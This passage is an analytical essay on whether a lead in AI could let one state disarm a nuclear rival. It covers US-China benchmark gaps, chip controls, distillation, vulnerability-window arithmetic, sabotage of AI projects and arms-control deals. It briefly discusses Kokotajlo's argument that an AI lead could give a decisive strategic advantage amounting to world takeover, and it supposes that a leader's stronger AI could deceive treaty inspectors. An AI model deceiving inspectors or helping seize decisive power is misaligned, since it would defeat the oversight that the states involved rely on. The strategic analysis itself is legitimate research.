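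Unknown inventions also expose a weakness in the software model, which assumes that the laggard could find any flaw if it searched hard enough. Suppose that only the leader's AI can recognise 5 of the 100 flaws. The laggard could find the other 95 and still leave those 5 for the leader. More searching wouldn't help until the laggard's AI could recognise them too. For flaws like these, the gap matters even when both sides' AI is very good.

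A laggard could be below the threshold for recognising a threat in other areas too. Simple countermeasures work only if somebody knows to use them. Soviet submarine crews often didn't know that American submarines were following them, so they had no reason to change course. If the leader detected submarines by a physical effect that the laggard's scientists had never studied, the laggard might keep working on quieter propellers instead of a countermeasure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. A laggard that far behind couldn't plan a defence against a threat it didn't understand.

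However, people have rarely removed every mouse from a large area, despite being much cleverer than mice. They can kill most of them easily, but the survivors are scattered, numerous and hard to find. The comparison is imperfect, since a country has far fewer submarines than a field has mice, but it shows that a huge gap in intelligence doesn't guarantee complete success.

The laggard can also take precautions that don't depend on identifying the threat. It can choose patrol routes at random, send orders over unrelated networks and leave sealed instructions with its crews. It can also keep several different kinds of weapon, since a new sensor that exposed every submarine wouldn't necessarily find launchers in tunnels. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake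 Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. That is less convincing, because lakes are small to search and Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep, well within the range of existing laser sensors.

### The premises that decide the matter

Fearon and his critics are partly answering different questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance that the level of AI both sides will reach makes possible some way to disarm a rival that no one has yet imagined. If it does, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the leader would find and build it before the laggard could respond. The laggard then has a 15 percent chance of facing a weapon it never planned for, which is a good reason to diversify its forces. But a leader that raced to build the weapon would have an 85 percent chance of gaining no usable lead from it, and even if it succeeded, it would still have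 to believe that the weapon would work. A government that considered the damage from retaliation ten times as large as the benefit of a successful strike would need a better than 90 percent chance of success.

That belief would be hard to justify for an invention that had never been used against a real enemy. *From AGI to ASI* points out that experiments have to run in real time when they can't be simulated precisely enough. The leader could secretly test a new sensor on the laggard's submarines for months, so the need for testing is a smaller obstacle to finding weapons than to destroying them all at once. Anyone who expects AI to make untested operations trustworthy has reason to worry about unknown inventions at a smaller gap than Fearon would.

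The laggard's safety depends on whether a single discovery could defeat all its protections. If its weapons survive for unrelated reasons, the leader needs several unknown inventions at about the same time. If it needs three, and each has an independent 15 percent chance, its chance of getting them all is about 0.3 percent. But the chances might not be independent, because an AI that can make one of the inventions might well be able to make the others. A country like Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, could lose its deterrent to a single discovery, and its own AI would have to be good enough to notice it.

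## How far behind are the nuclear-armed rivals?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that the case for racing depends on the assumption that a state would gain a decisive advantage by controlling AGI while its competitors do not. How long competitors would go without AGI depends partly on how far behind they are now. China is some months behind the United States in AI. Russia has about seven times as many warheads as China but builds almost no frontier AI.

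### How many months behind is China?

Pimpale puts the American lead at seven months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likewise found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It also found that every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, using a statistical model to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each AI is from their scores. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 145.1 in November 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in March and OpenAI's o3 146.8 in April, so Kimi was about seven months behind. But Kimi's true score could plausibly be about two points higher or lower. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier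 has been rising by 14 points a year, so that uncertainty alone could change the lag by nearly two months either way.

The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a simpler version of this method. In its evaluation of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI (2026) gave each AI a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the chance of success is

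1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

An AI whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated capability and difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 tests. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On a task where DeepSeek's model has an even chance of succeeding, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

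DeepSeek's model appeared only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public. DeepSeek's model scored within about three points of GPT-5.5 on public mathematics competitions, but on an unpublished programming test it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so those tests tend to make the gap look smaller.

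The same model can therefore be two months behind or eight. The table shows how many months earlier an American model reached the level of each of two Chinese models. The first row comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* and uses an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which averages test scores with fixed weights. The other rows come from CAISI, including its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

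| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 | 6 |
| CAISI, hacking | not given | 4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
| AISI, attacks on simulated networks | more than 7 | almost 7 |

The network attacks take many steps in sequence, and the Chinese models do worse on them than on short tasks. A real attack on a nuclear command network would also take many steps, so the longer lag may be more relevant. But AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than short tasks.

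When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some analysts thought the gap had almost closed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week after the release, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test in which AI models tried to exploit 41 flaws in browser software. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) put Kimi K3 less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but four to five months behind on Epoch AI's scale.

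The newest results also conflict. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, was about as good at attacking networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". But the Chinese business news site Huxiu reports in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) that the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 4 in January.

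Part of that change comes from the index itself, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 points in October (Schock, 2026, *Aufholjagd: Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*) but only 46 or 47 by December (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). The rest is real, since the best American score rose by seven points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by one.

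Percentages can be even more misleading. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. On Epoch AI's scale, a 2.7 percent lead over GPT-5 would be four points, or more than three months of progress.

Most of the broader or harder tests put China four to eight months behind in 2026. Pimpale's seven months is within that range, though most of the more recent results are lower.

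### What the published figures leave out

These figures show how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. The time lead, which is measured forward from now, could be longer. In July, scaling01 estimated from past trends that China would need about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The estimate was about nine months if Moonshot or Z.ai, the maker of GLM, kept up its faster pace. Both estimates may have been too long, at least for hacking, since AISI's result means that China needed only about four months to match Mythos 5.

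Most of the figures also measure the gap on the day a Chinese model comes out, when it is smallest. The gap then grows until the next Chinese release.

A month of lead may also be worth more than it used to be. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but adds that "the months are denser now". Figures from Epoch AI support this. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been on average four months behind the best closed ones and 8 points behind in capability. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to gain 8 points, so it must recently have moved faster than that, or in jumps.

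Unreleased models probably make the true gap larger than the public one. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If American companies typically hold their best models for four months before release and Chinese companies for one, the true gap is three months longer. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after announcing it, so outsiders can probably see most of what it has. A secret Chinese military programme could make the gap smaller, but it would need a great many chips.

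Chips also limit how many copies of an AI a state can run. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. If their models were equally good and the same size, OpenAI could run more than 36 copies for every one of DeepSeek's. This would matter a lot for designing interceptors or searching software for flaws, where many copies can work in parallel. But the estimate compares only two companies, and in an emergency the Chinese government could pool chips from many companies.

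### What narrows and widens the gap

Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, so each can build on the others' work. They may also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

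Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped. Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, but scaling01 points out that following is easier than leading and that developers can train for well-known tests. Distillation copies only what the stronger model reveals. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking, which would make sense if American safeguards had kept answers about hacking out of the copied material.

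Rivals can't distill a model they can't use. A government planning to use AI to develop a disarming capability would probably keep its best models secret, so the gap might widen when it mattered most. Secrecy is less effective against spies. If China stole a model's parameters, the time lead would almost disappear immediately, although China would still need chips to run the model.

The United States is trying to restrict those chips. Chinese companies have obtained banned Nvidia chips through smugglers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and have rented chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). EconoTimes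 reports that such limits could delay Z.ai's next model into 2027 and lengthen the gap between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or more.

Suppose each new Chinese model is four months behind at release. With a release every six months, the gap grows from four months to ten before the next one, and averages seven. With a release every 12 months, it grows to 16 and averages ten. The rule could therefore add about three months to the average gap even if new models were still only four months behind at release. The real effect could be smaller because several Chinese companies release models at different times, or larger because a company with fewer chips may also build weaker models.

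American companies are also using their own AI to speed up research. Huxiu reports that Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1 percent. AI agents at OpenAI now do 5.7 days of work for each day a researcher works, up from half a day. If better AI helps build better AI, the side that is ahead will tend to pull further ahead. Chinese companies are automating their research too, but with weaker models and fewer copies of them.

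### AI and arsenals together

China, the country closest to the United States in AI, has a much smaller nuclear arsenal than Russia. The figures in the table are rounded public estimates, most of which come originally from Kristensen, Korda and their colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists. The mobile launcher counts include only long-range systems, and the warhead counts exclude retired warheads.

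| Country | Warheads | Missile submarines | Mobile launchers | Frontier AI of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 14 | 0 | Yes |
| Russia | 4,300 | 12 | 200 | Almost none |
| China | 620 | 6 | More than 100 | Months behind |
| France | 290 | 4 | 0 | Little |
| Britain | 225 | 4 | 0 | Little |

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have roughly 200 warheads or fewer each and no frontier AI.

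Differences in readiness are even greater. Russia has about 1,700 warheads on missiles or at bomber bases. A strike that destroyed 98 percent of them would leave about 34, which may be as many as China has deployed in total.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* nevertheless predicts that China would be the hardest rival to disarm, because it has its own AI industry. China could use AI to automate its factories, develop new weapons and protect its leaders from manipulation by American AI. Even if these measures were imperfect, they would leave the United States too uncertain to attack. China could use the time to strengthen its forces, which would gain it still more time.

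This reasoning is convincing for a contest that lasts for years, as long as each new protection is ready before the last one fails. It is less convincing for a surprise attack outside a crisis, when most of China's warheads are in storage. AI can't make up for this weakness, but China could fix it without AI by keeping more warheads on missiles and more submarines at sea, though that would increase the risk of an accident or an unauthorised launch.

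The author thinks Russia would be more exposed over time. If the United States and China automated their economies, Russia would be left with little influence apart from its nuclear weapons. Without attacking, the leader could make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, until Russia collapsed politically as the Soviet Union did. The author admits that nobody can predict which demand would start a nuclear war.

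But the Soviet collapse is also evidence against this argument. The Soviet state fell apart and its economy shrank, yet nobody disarmed it, and Russia inherited the arsenal. A poor country can still retaliate, which is why America's far larger economy gives it so little leverage over Russia today. Poverty can weaken an arsenal, though, by leaving too little money to maintain it. Russia's missile submarines rarely went on patrol in the years after the Soviet collapse, and in 2002 they reportedly made no patrols. A long economic decline could therefore leave Russia's forces vulnerable, but slowly enough for Russia to see it coming.

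### Could Russia borrow the AI it needs?

Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s Russia's armed forces will use only downloadable models, several years behind the frontier, because relying on a foreign AI service would be too risky. Today the best downloadable models are only months behind. AISI's December result means Russia can already download a model about as good at hacking as the best American models were in June. China can't take back a model it has published, though it could stop publishing new ones.

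Russia needs chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of about ten B300 chips, so 1,000 smuggled chips could run about 100 copies, compared with about 180,000 on the computing power that Huxiu attributes to OpenAI. With so few copies, Russia couldn't compete at designing thousands of new weapons, but it might have enough to check the limited amount of software in its own command network. It wouldn't have to trust the Chinese model completely, since a separate program could check any proofs the model wrote about the software.

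China would also have reasons to help Russia. If the United States disarmed Russia, China would be its only major nuclear rival left. In 2019 President Putin said that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system, so the two countries have already cooperated on nuclear defences. China might share finished products, such as decoy designs or warnings from its satellites, and keep its best AI models to itself. Russia would then depend on China, which could withdraw its help in a crisis.

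AI developed elsewhere is least useful to Russia where it would have to build something large, such as a network of seabed microphones. But many measures that protect launchers and submarines need little AI, and with its large arsenal, Russia can lose more weapons and still retaliate. Russia probably needs good AI mainly to protect its command network and to notice new threats, and downloadable models could help with both.

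### Smaller powers

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the smaller nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm, because they have fewer warheads, fewer ways to deliver them and less economic independence. North Korea, for instance, depends on China for coal and food.

A strike is easier against a rival with few submarines at sea. Britain usually has only one, so a leader that wanted to be 95 percent sure of success would need a 95 percent chance of destroying that submarine. If there were ten, it would need a 99.5 percent chance of destroying each. But a single British submarine is no easier to find than one of many, and it can still destroy several cities.

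The United States has been decades ahead of North Korea in military technology since the North's first nuclear test in 2006, but it has never attempted a disarming strike. North Korea's nuclear weapons are not the only reason to hesitate, since it could also shell Seoul with ordinary artillery, and an attack might bring China into the war. Still, a technological lead far larger than the one the United States has over China has not been enough against one of the weakest nuclear powers.

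Alliances can also protect small arsenals and make large ones harder to attack. Pimpale notes that NATO members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so a country that struck the United States might have to disarm Britain and France at the same time. He thinks it is very unclear whether they would keep that promise, but an attacker couldn't assume they would break it.

### If China takes the lead

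Pimpale thinks the American lead could easily reverse. The longer advanced AI takes to arrive, the more China would benefit from its greater capacity to build chips and power data centres. Trends in model performance are inconclusive. In July, scaling01 found that, if trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on Epoch AI's scale. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index has since widened.

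If China led in AI, it would be well placed to mass-produce what a strike needs, such as underwater drones and satellites. The United States has no mobile land-based launchers, so China could concentrate on silos, bombers and submarines, though the submarines would be spread across oceans. America's nuclear-armed allies, Britain and France, would make the search harder. If China had a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine, adding one British and one French submarine to ten American ones would cut its chance of destroying them all from 60 to 54 percent.

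China also has too few warheads for a disarming strike. The United States has about 400 missiles in silos, and aiming two warheads at each would take 800, more than China's stockpile. None would be left for submarine bases, bomber airfields or areas of ocean where submarines might be hiding. China could build more warheads or use accurate conventional missiles against the silos, but its cruise missiles would have to cross the Pacific, giving the United States hours to respond if it detected them.

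## Can the leader act before the rival adapts?

How quickly the leader builds what it needs and acts can matter more than the size of its lead. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a vulnerability window opens only if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. He doesn't estimate either speed, but a simple timetable shows which delays matter most.

### A timetable for both sides

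Start counting on the day the leader has good enough AI for the task. Its new military system works after the fielding time, F. The laggard can respond in two ways. It can notice the threat after D months and take simple countermeasures, such as covering its roads, which take another S months. Or it can catch up in AI after the time lead, L, and then use that AI to design and build countermeasures, which takes K months. The laggard has countered the system by the earlier of these two dates:

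D + S or L + K

A vulnerability window exists only if F comes before both dates, and it lasts from F until the earlier one. The second date is based on the assumption that the laggard will recognise the danger once its own AI is as good as the leader's was, even if no spy has reported it.

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead before it could disarm its rival. Suppose the lead is seven months and the laggard needs 12 months to build countermeasures with its improved AI. Even if the laggard notices nothing for the first seven months, its countermeasures will be ready after 19 months, while the leader will need 24 to 60 months to be ready to strike. With the other numbers unchanged, the leader could strike before the countermeasures were ready only if its lead were more than 12 months at the short end of Pimpale's range, or more than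 48 months at the long end.

The 12-month figure for countermeasures is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the laggard's only answer to a new sensor were quieter submarines, which Pimpale estimates would take at least five years, it would stay exposed until at least month 67. A leader that fielded the sensor in 24 months would then have more than three and a half years to strike. A laggard that can put more of its missiles on covered roads is in much less danger than one that has to replace its fleet.

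Hidden software attacks could give the leader a window even with a short lead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader can break into the laggard's command network after two months, and that the laggard needs six months to find and repair the flaws once its AI has caught up. If the laggard catches up in month 7 and notices nothing before then, the window lasts from month 2 to month 13, or 11 months.

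But a disarming strike requires more than disabling the command network, and every part of it has to work on the same day. The leader can strike only after its slowest system is ready and before the laggard counters any of its systems. In these examples, the leader could disable the network from month 2 to month 13 and track submarines from month 24 to month 67. Both windows are long, but they don't overlap, so the leader would have to find new flaws in the network by month 24, when the laggard's AI would be searching for them too.

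The leader would also use up part of any window checking that its system worked. If a president wanted to see six months of correct predictions first, an 11-month window would shrink to five. The leader also wouldn't know when the window would close, because the laggard would have a strong reason to hide its repairs.

### When the leader answers the countermeasures

Pimpale thinks later rounds favour the leader, because its stronger AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could produce the next. He also says preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than defending against retaliation.

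Both points fit into one calculation. Suppose the leader needs a months to restore a capability that the laggard has countered, and the laggard then needs b months to counter it again. Over many rounds, the capability works for this share of the time:

b / (a + b)

If the leader needs six months to restore a capability and the laggard needs nine to counter it again, the capability works 60 percent of the time. If the strike depends on three capabilities that work or fail independently, all three work at once about 22 percent of the time. If the leader instead needs 24 months to launch new satellites and the laggard needs six to build more covers or decoys, each capability works 20 percent of the time, and all three work at once less than 1 percent of the time. A laggard with weaker AI can therefore keep up if its countermeasures are easier to build than the leader's weapons.

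### Research at ten times the normal pace

The laggard is in most danger if AI starts to speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who, like Aschenbrenner, think AI is likely to bring ten years of progress every year unless countries agree to slow down. At that pace, a seven-month lead would amount to nearly six years of progress.

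*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, contrasts two views that national leaders are hearing about whether AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that AI might slow science down, because good predictions from a wrong theory could keep researchers using that theory for longer.

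Even if research does speed up, the leader still has to build things. Pimpale cites Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a job can't make the whole job shorter than its remaining parts. Suppose AI can't shorten a share s of the work, such as construction, launches and field tests, but makes the rest go ten times faster. The time needed then falls to this fraction of what it was:

s + (1 − s) / 10

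The table applies the speed-up to both sides. It assumes that without the speed-up, the leader would need 36 months to field its system and the laggard would need 12 months to build countermeasures. It also assumes that the lead stays at seven months and that the laggard doesn't notice the threat early.

| Share of the work AI can't speed up | Leader's system works | Laggard has countered it | Window |
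|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Month 19.8 | Month 13.6 | None |
| 20% | Month 10.1 | Month 10.4 | About a week |
| 10% | Month 6.8 | Month 9.3 | 2.4 months |
| 0% | Month 3.6 | Month 8.2 | 4.6 months |

Faster research helps the leader here because it shortens the building time on both sides while the lead remains seven months. But if AI can speed up at most about 29 percent of the work, the leader has no window to act before the rival adapts, even if research becomes instantaneous.

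Nobody has measured that share, and it probably varies widely. Pimpale expects the pace of missile defence to depend largely on production and rocket launches, so most of that work might not speed up much. For software that analyses intelligence the leader already collects, the share could be close to zero. Robots that build factories and satellites could also reduce the share for hardware, but the leader would have to build them first.

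Armed forces also need time to learn to use new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and bureaucracy to take much longer than the technical breakthrough. Both sides face these delays, but the leader's forces would have to learn an operation that nobody has ever carried out, while a frightened rival could order its launchers out of their garages without writing a new doctrine.

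### A century of submarine detection in ten years

Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress. The United States is building 12 Columbia-class missile submarines, which are meant to serve for decades. Before the last one went on its first patrol, detection science would be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

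In this scenario, the age of the submarines matters more than the gap between the two countries. A laggard seven months behind in 2040 would have gained about 94 years of progress, compared with the leader's 100. A submarine designed before 2030 would be almost as exposed to the laggard's sensors as to the leader's, so both countries might have to rely on other weapons. The leader would gain an advantage only if it deployed its sensors first and struck before the laggard had done the same or moved its missiles elsewhere.

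The example also covers only scientific knowledge. A country would still have to install sensors across whole oceans. Pruet and colleagues mention one possible route, the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Such materials would make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

### Does a lead last when progress speeds up?

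The table is based on a constant lead of seven months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, made a well-known argument about this in 2019 and then withdrew part of it. He asked whether one group could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden jump in AI progress. He defined that as enough of an advantage to take over the world.

Kokotajlo argued that a 30-year lead in technology has probably been enough to dominate the world since the Industrial Revolution, though for much of history before that it probably wasn't. He inferred that if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, so he thought there was a reasonable chance that somebody would keep one long enough to use it.

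*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* corrects an earlier argument in which its author confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 discoveries that the laggard lacks, and the laggard makes ten a month, the lead is ten months. If the laggard's pace rises to 100 a month, the same 100 discoveries are a lead of only one month, and the leader would need 1,000 to stay ten months ahead.

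He compares the two sides to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if each side relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from research that everyone can use, it's like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in time becomes much shorter.

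AI progress in the United States and China is partly shared and partly separate. Both countries can use published research and downloadable models, but a secret military programme would share much less. If the laggard also has fewer chips, its progress will accelerate more slowly, so its delay could grow.

In the discussion below the review, one reader suggests that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, which would make discoveries easier to keep secret. Kokotajlo agrees but isn't sure this would be enough to stop the lead from shrinking. He answers "maybe" when another reader asks whether dominance depends on being ahead in ideas, in which case a shrinking lead in time wouldn't matter.

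A disarming strike depends on both a lead in ideas, which determines what the leader can design, and a lead in time, which determines whether it can build the design before the laggard catches up. Kokotajlo quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this could take less and less time as progress speeds up. That is plausible for an ordinary war, but the history of conquest before nuclear weapons doesn't show how large a lead a country would need to avoid nuclear retaliation.

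### Secret and visible preparation

How soon the rival notices depends on what the leader is building, since software is much easier to hide than a missile defence or sensors across an ocean. Research has also become easier to hide. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), testing a thousand new algorithms for factorising numbers, a problem whose difficulty much cryptography relies on, costs a few hundred dollars and takes minutes. A state could do this without hiring many experts, whose absence from universities might reveal the project.

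Governments kept important discoveries secret long before AI. Pruet and colleagues recall that Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography years before anyone published it. They also suggest that major discoveries may happen inside a data centre, where outsiders could observe almost nothing. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats this as an important difference between AI and nuclear weapons, since a state may not be able to tell when its rival crosses a threshold in AI.

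But the longer a project lasts, the harder it is to keep secret. If the laggard has a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a project, the chance of keeping it secret is about 90 percent for a two-month software project, 29 percent for a two-year project, and 5 percent for a five-year project.

Pimpale compares a surprise strike with openly building forces that the laggard can't resist. Secrecy delays countermeasures and lets the leader use methods it couldn't use openly, such as putting weapons in orbit disguised as a data centre, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty. But a single spy could ruin the plan, and the leader would have to fight a nuclear war to gain anything from it. An open build-up might make the laggard give in without a war and would be less vulnerable to espionage, but the laggard would start working on countermeasures at once.

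A leader that prepared in secret would lose the benefit of secrecy if it then made threats, because it would have to reveal some of its capabilities to be believed. The laggard would then need only the S months that simple countermeasures take. If covering roads took three months, the leader would have three months to get what it wanted or attack.

A rival that notices a threat may still respond slowly. The Soviet Navy stayed exposed for more than a decade after learning of American plans to trail its submarines. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons whatever course the race takes. A laggard could likewise store covers and practise moving its launchers, which could shorten S before it knew what the threat was.

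### More weapons and higher alert

The laggard could also build more weapons. Pimpale notes that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its stockpile in the 1980s in response to American work on missile defence. Nuclear weapons and missiles are old technology that a country can mass-produce without advanced AI. A larger arsenal lengthens the leader's fielding time, because the leader needs more satellites, warheads and interceptors to counter it. Pimpale doubts that a buildup can work indefinitely. Past arms races often ended because they cost both sides about the same, but AI would reduce costs more for the leader, giving it less reason to stop.

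Raising the alert level is much faster than building anything new. A country could send out its launchers and submarines and put stored warheads on its missiles in days or weeks. It couldn't easily stay on high alert for years, though, because crews tire and equipment wears out. Winter-Levy adds that even driving launchers faster to make them harder to hit would increase the risk of an accident.

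Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe more extreme responses. A frightened country might program its missiles to launch automatically unless officials regularly sent a coded message to cancel the launch. An attack that cut off the command network would then cause the retaliation it was meant to prevent. A weaker state could also threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which would harm everyone through its effects on the climate and which missile defence couldn't stop. Goldstein and Salib call such measures "extraordinarily dangerous" because they would greatly increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Pimpale thinks similar threats based on fallout would work as a deterrent but would harm the laggard far more than the leader and turn other countries against the laggard.

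### Stealing or sabotaging the leader's AI

The laggard could try to reduce the AI lead instead of countering the weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that current security can't keep determined states from stealing AI models. In the software example, if the laggard stole the leader's model on the first day and had the chips and skill to use it, it would finish its repairs in month 6 instead of month 13. The window would then shrink from 11 months to 4.

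Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use sabotage as well. A state that feared a rival's superintelligence would start with spying, move on to covert sabotage by insiders and hackers, and in an extreme case attack data centres. Each state would know that the other could do this, so neither would race for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

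Even one insider can do serious damage. Pimpale cites an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who apparently disrupted colleagues' training runs for months in 2024 so that his own project would get more computing power. Pimpale thinks a state that combined many sabotage methods could delay a rival by several months but not stop it permanently. If sabotage delayed the leader by six months while the laggard kept working, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month, and the software window would shrink to five months.

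Sabotage is difficult to time. It works best before the leader has the AI it needs. Afterwards, destroying data centres would mainly prevent the training of new models, since running existing ones takes far less computing power. Sabotage also interferes with theft, because both need access to the same organisations and a saboteur who gets caught loses access that could have been used for spying. Pimpale therefore expects intelligence services to steal in normal times and save sabotage for when delay is urgent.

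*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that the threat is credible. It argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that such threats work only if security at AI projects is good enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects.

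In the IAPS paper on deterrence, Oscar Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen, and about a 17 percent chance that China would attack successfully but the United States would not back down, which could lead to a major war.

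### Could the two countries make a deal?

Both countries would save a lot by agreeing to avoid an arms race, but Pimpale expects the laggard to dislike the terms. If the leader thinks its position will improve, it will want at least as much as it could get by waiting, even if the gap is still small. He suggests the laggard might have to offer natural resources, access to its markets or a share of its future claims in space. He thinks the laggard should probably accept, because later offers would be worse. That advice is sound only if the gap would keep growing, so a laggard that expects to catch up within a year should wait.

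The laggard would also have to believe the leader's promises. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two problems. A penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but mean little once AI has made the leader far richer and stronger. The leader's intentions may also change if a new government takes office or the current one becomes more ambitious once domination is within reach.

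Pimpale proposes that the leader put up collateral, such as military technology or even the parameters of an AI model, which the laggard would receive if the leader broke the agreement. AI inspectors could examine secret sites, report only whether they found a violation, and then have their memories erased. But the laggard would have to trust inspectors that the leader's stronger AI might be able to deceive. Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose more openness from the start. Under their plan, *AI 2040*, the United States and China would make their AI research highly transparent to each other to delay superintelligence, according to Lawfare.

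Patell and Guest point out that a rival might expect any American advantage to be temporary. That expectation can also make an agreement easier, because the agreement would have to last only until the rival caught up or found another way to protect itself.

### Striking before the window opens

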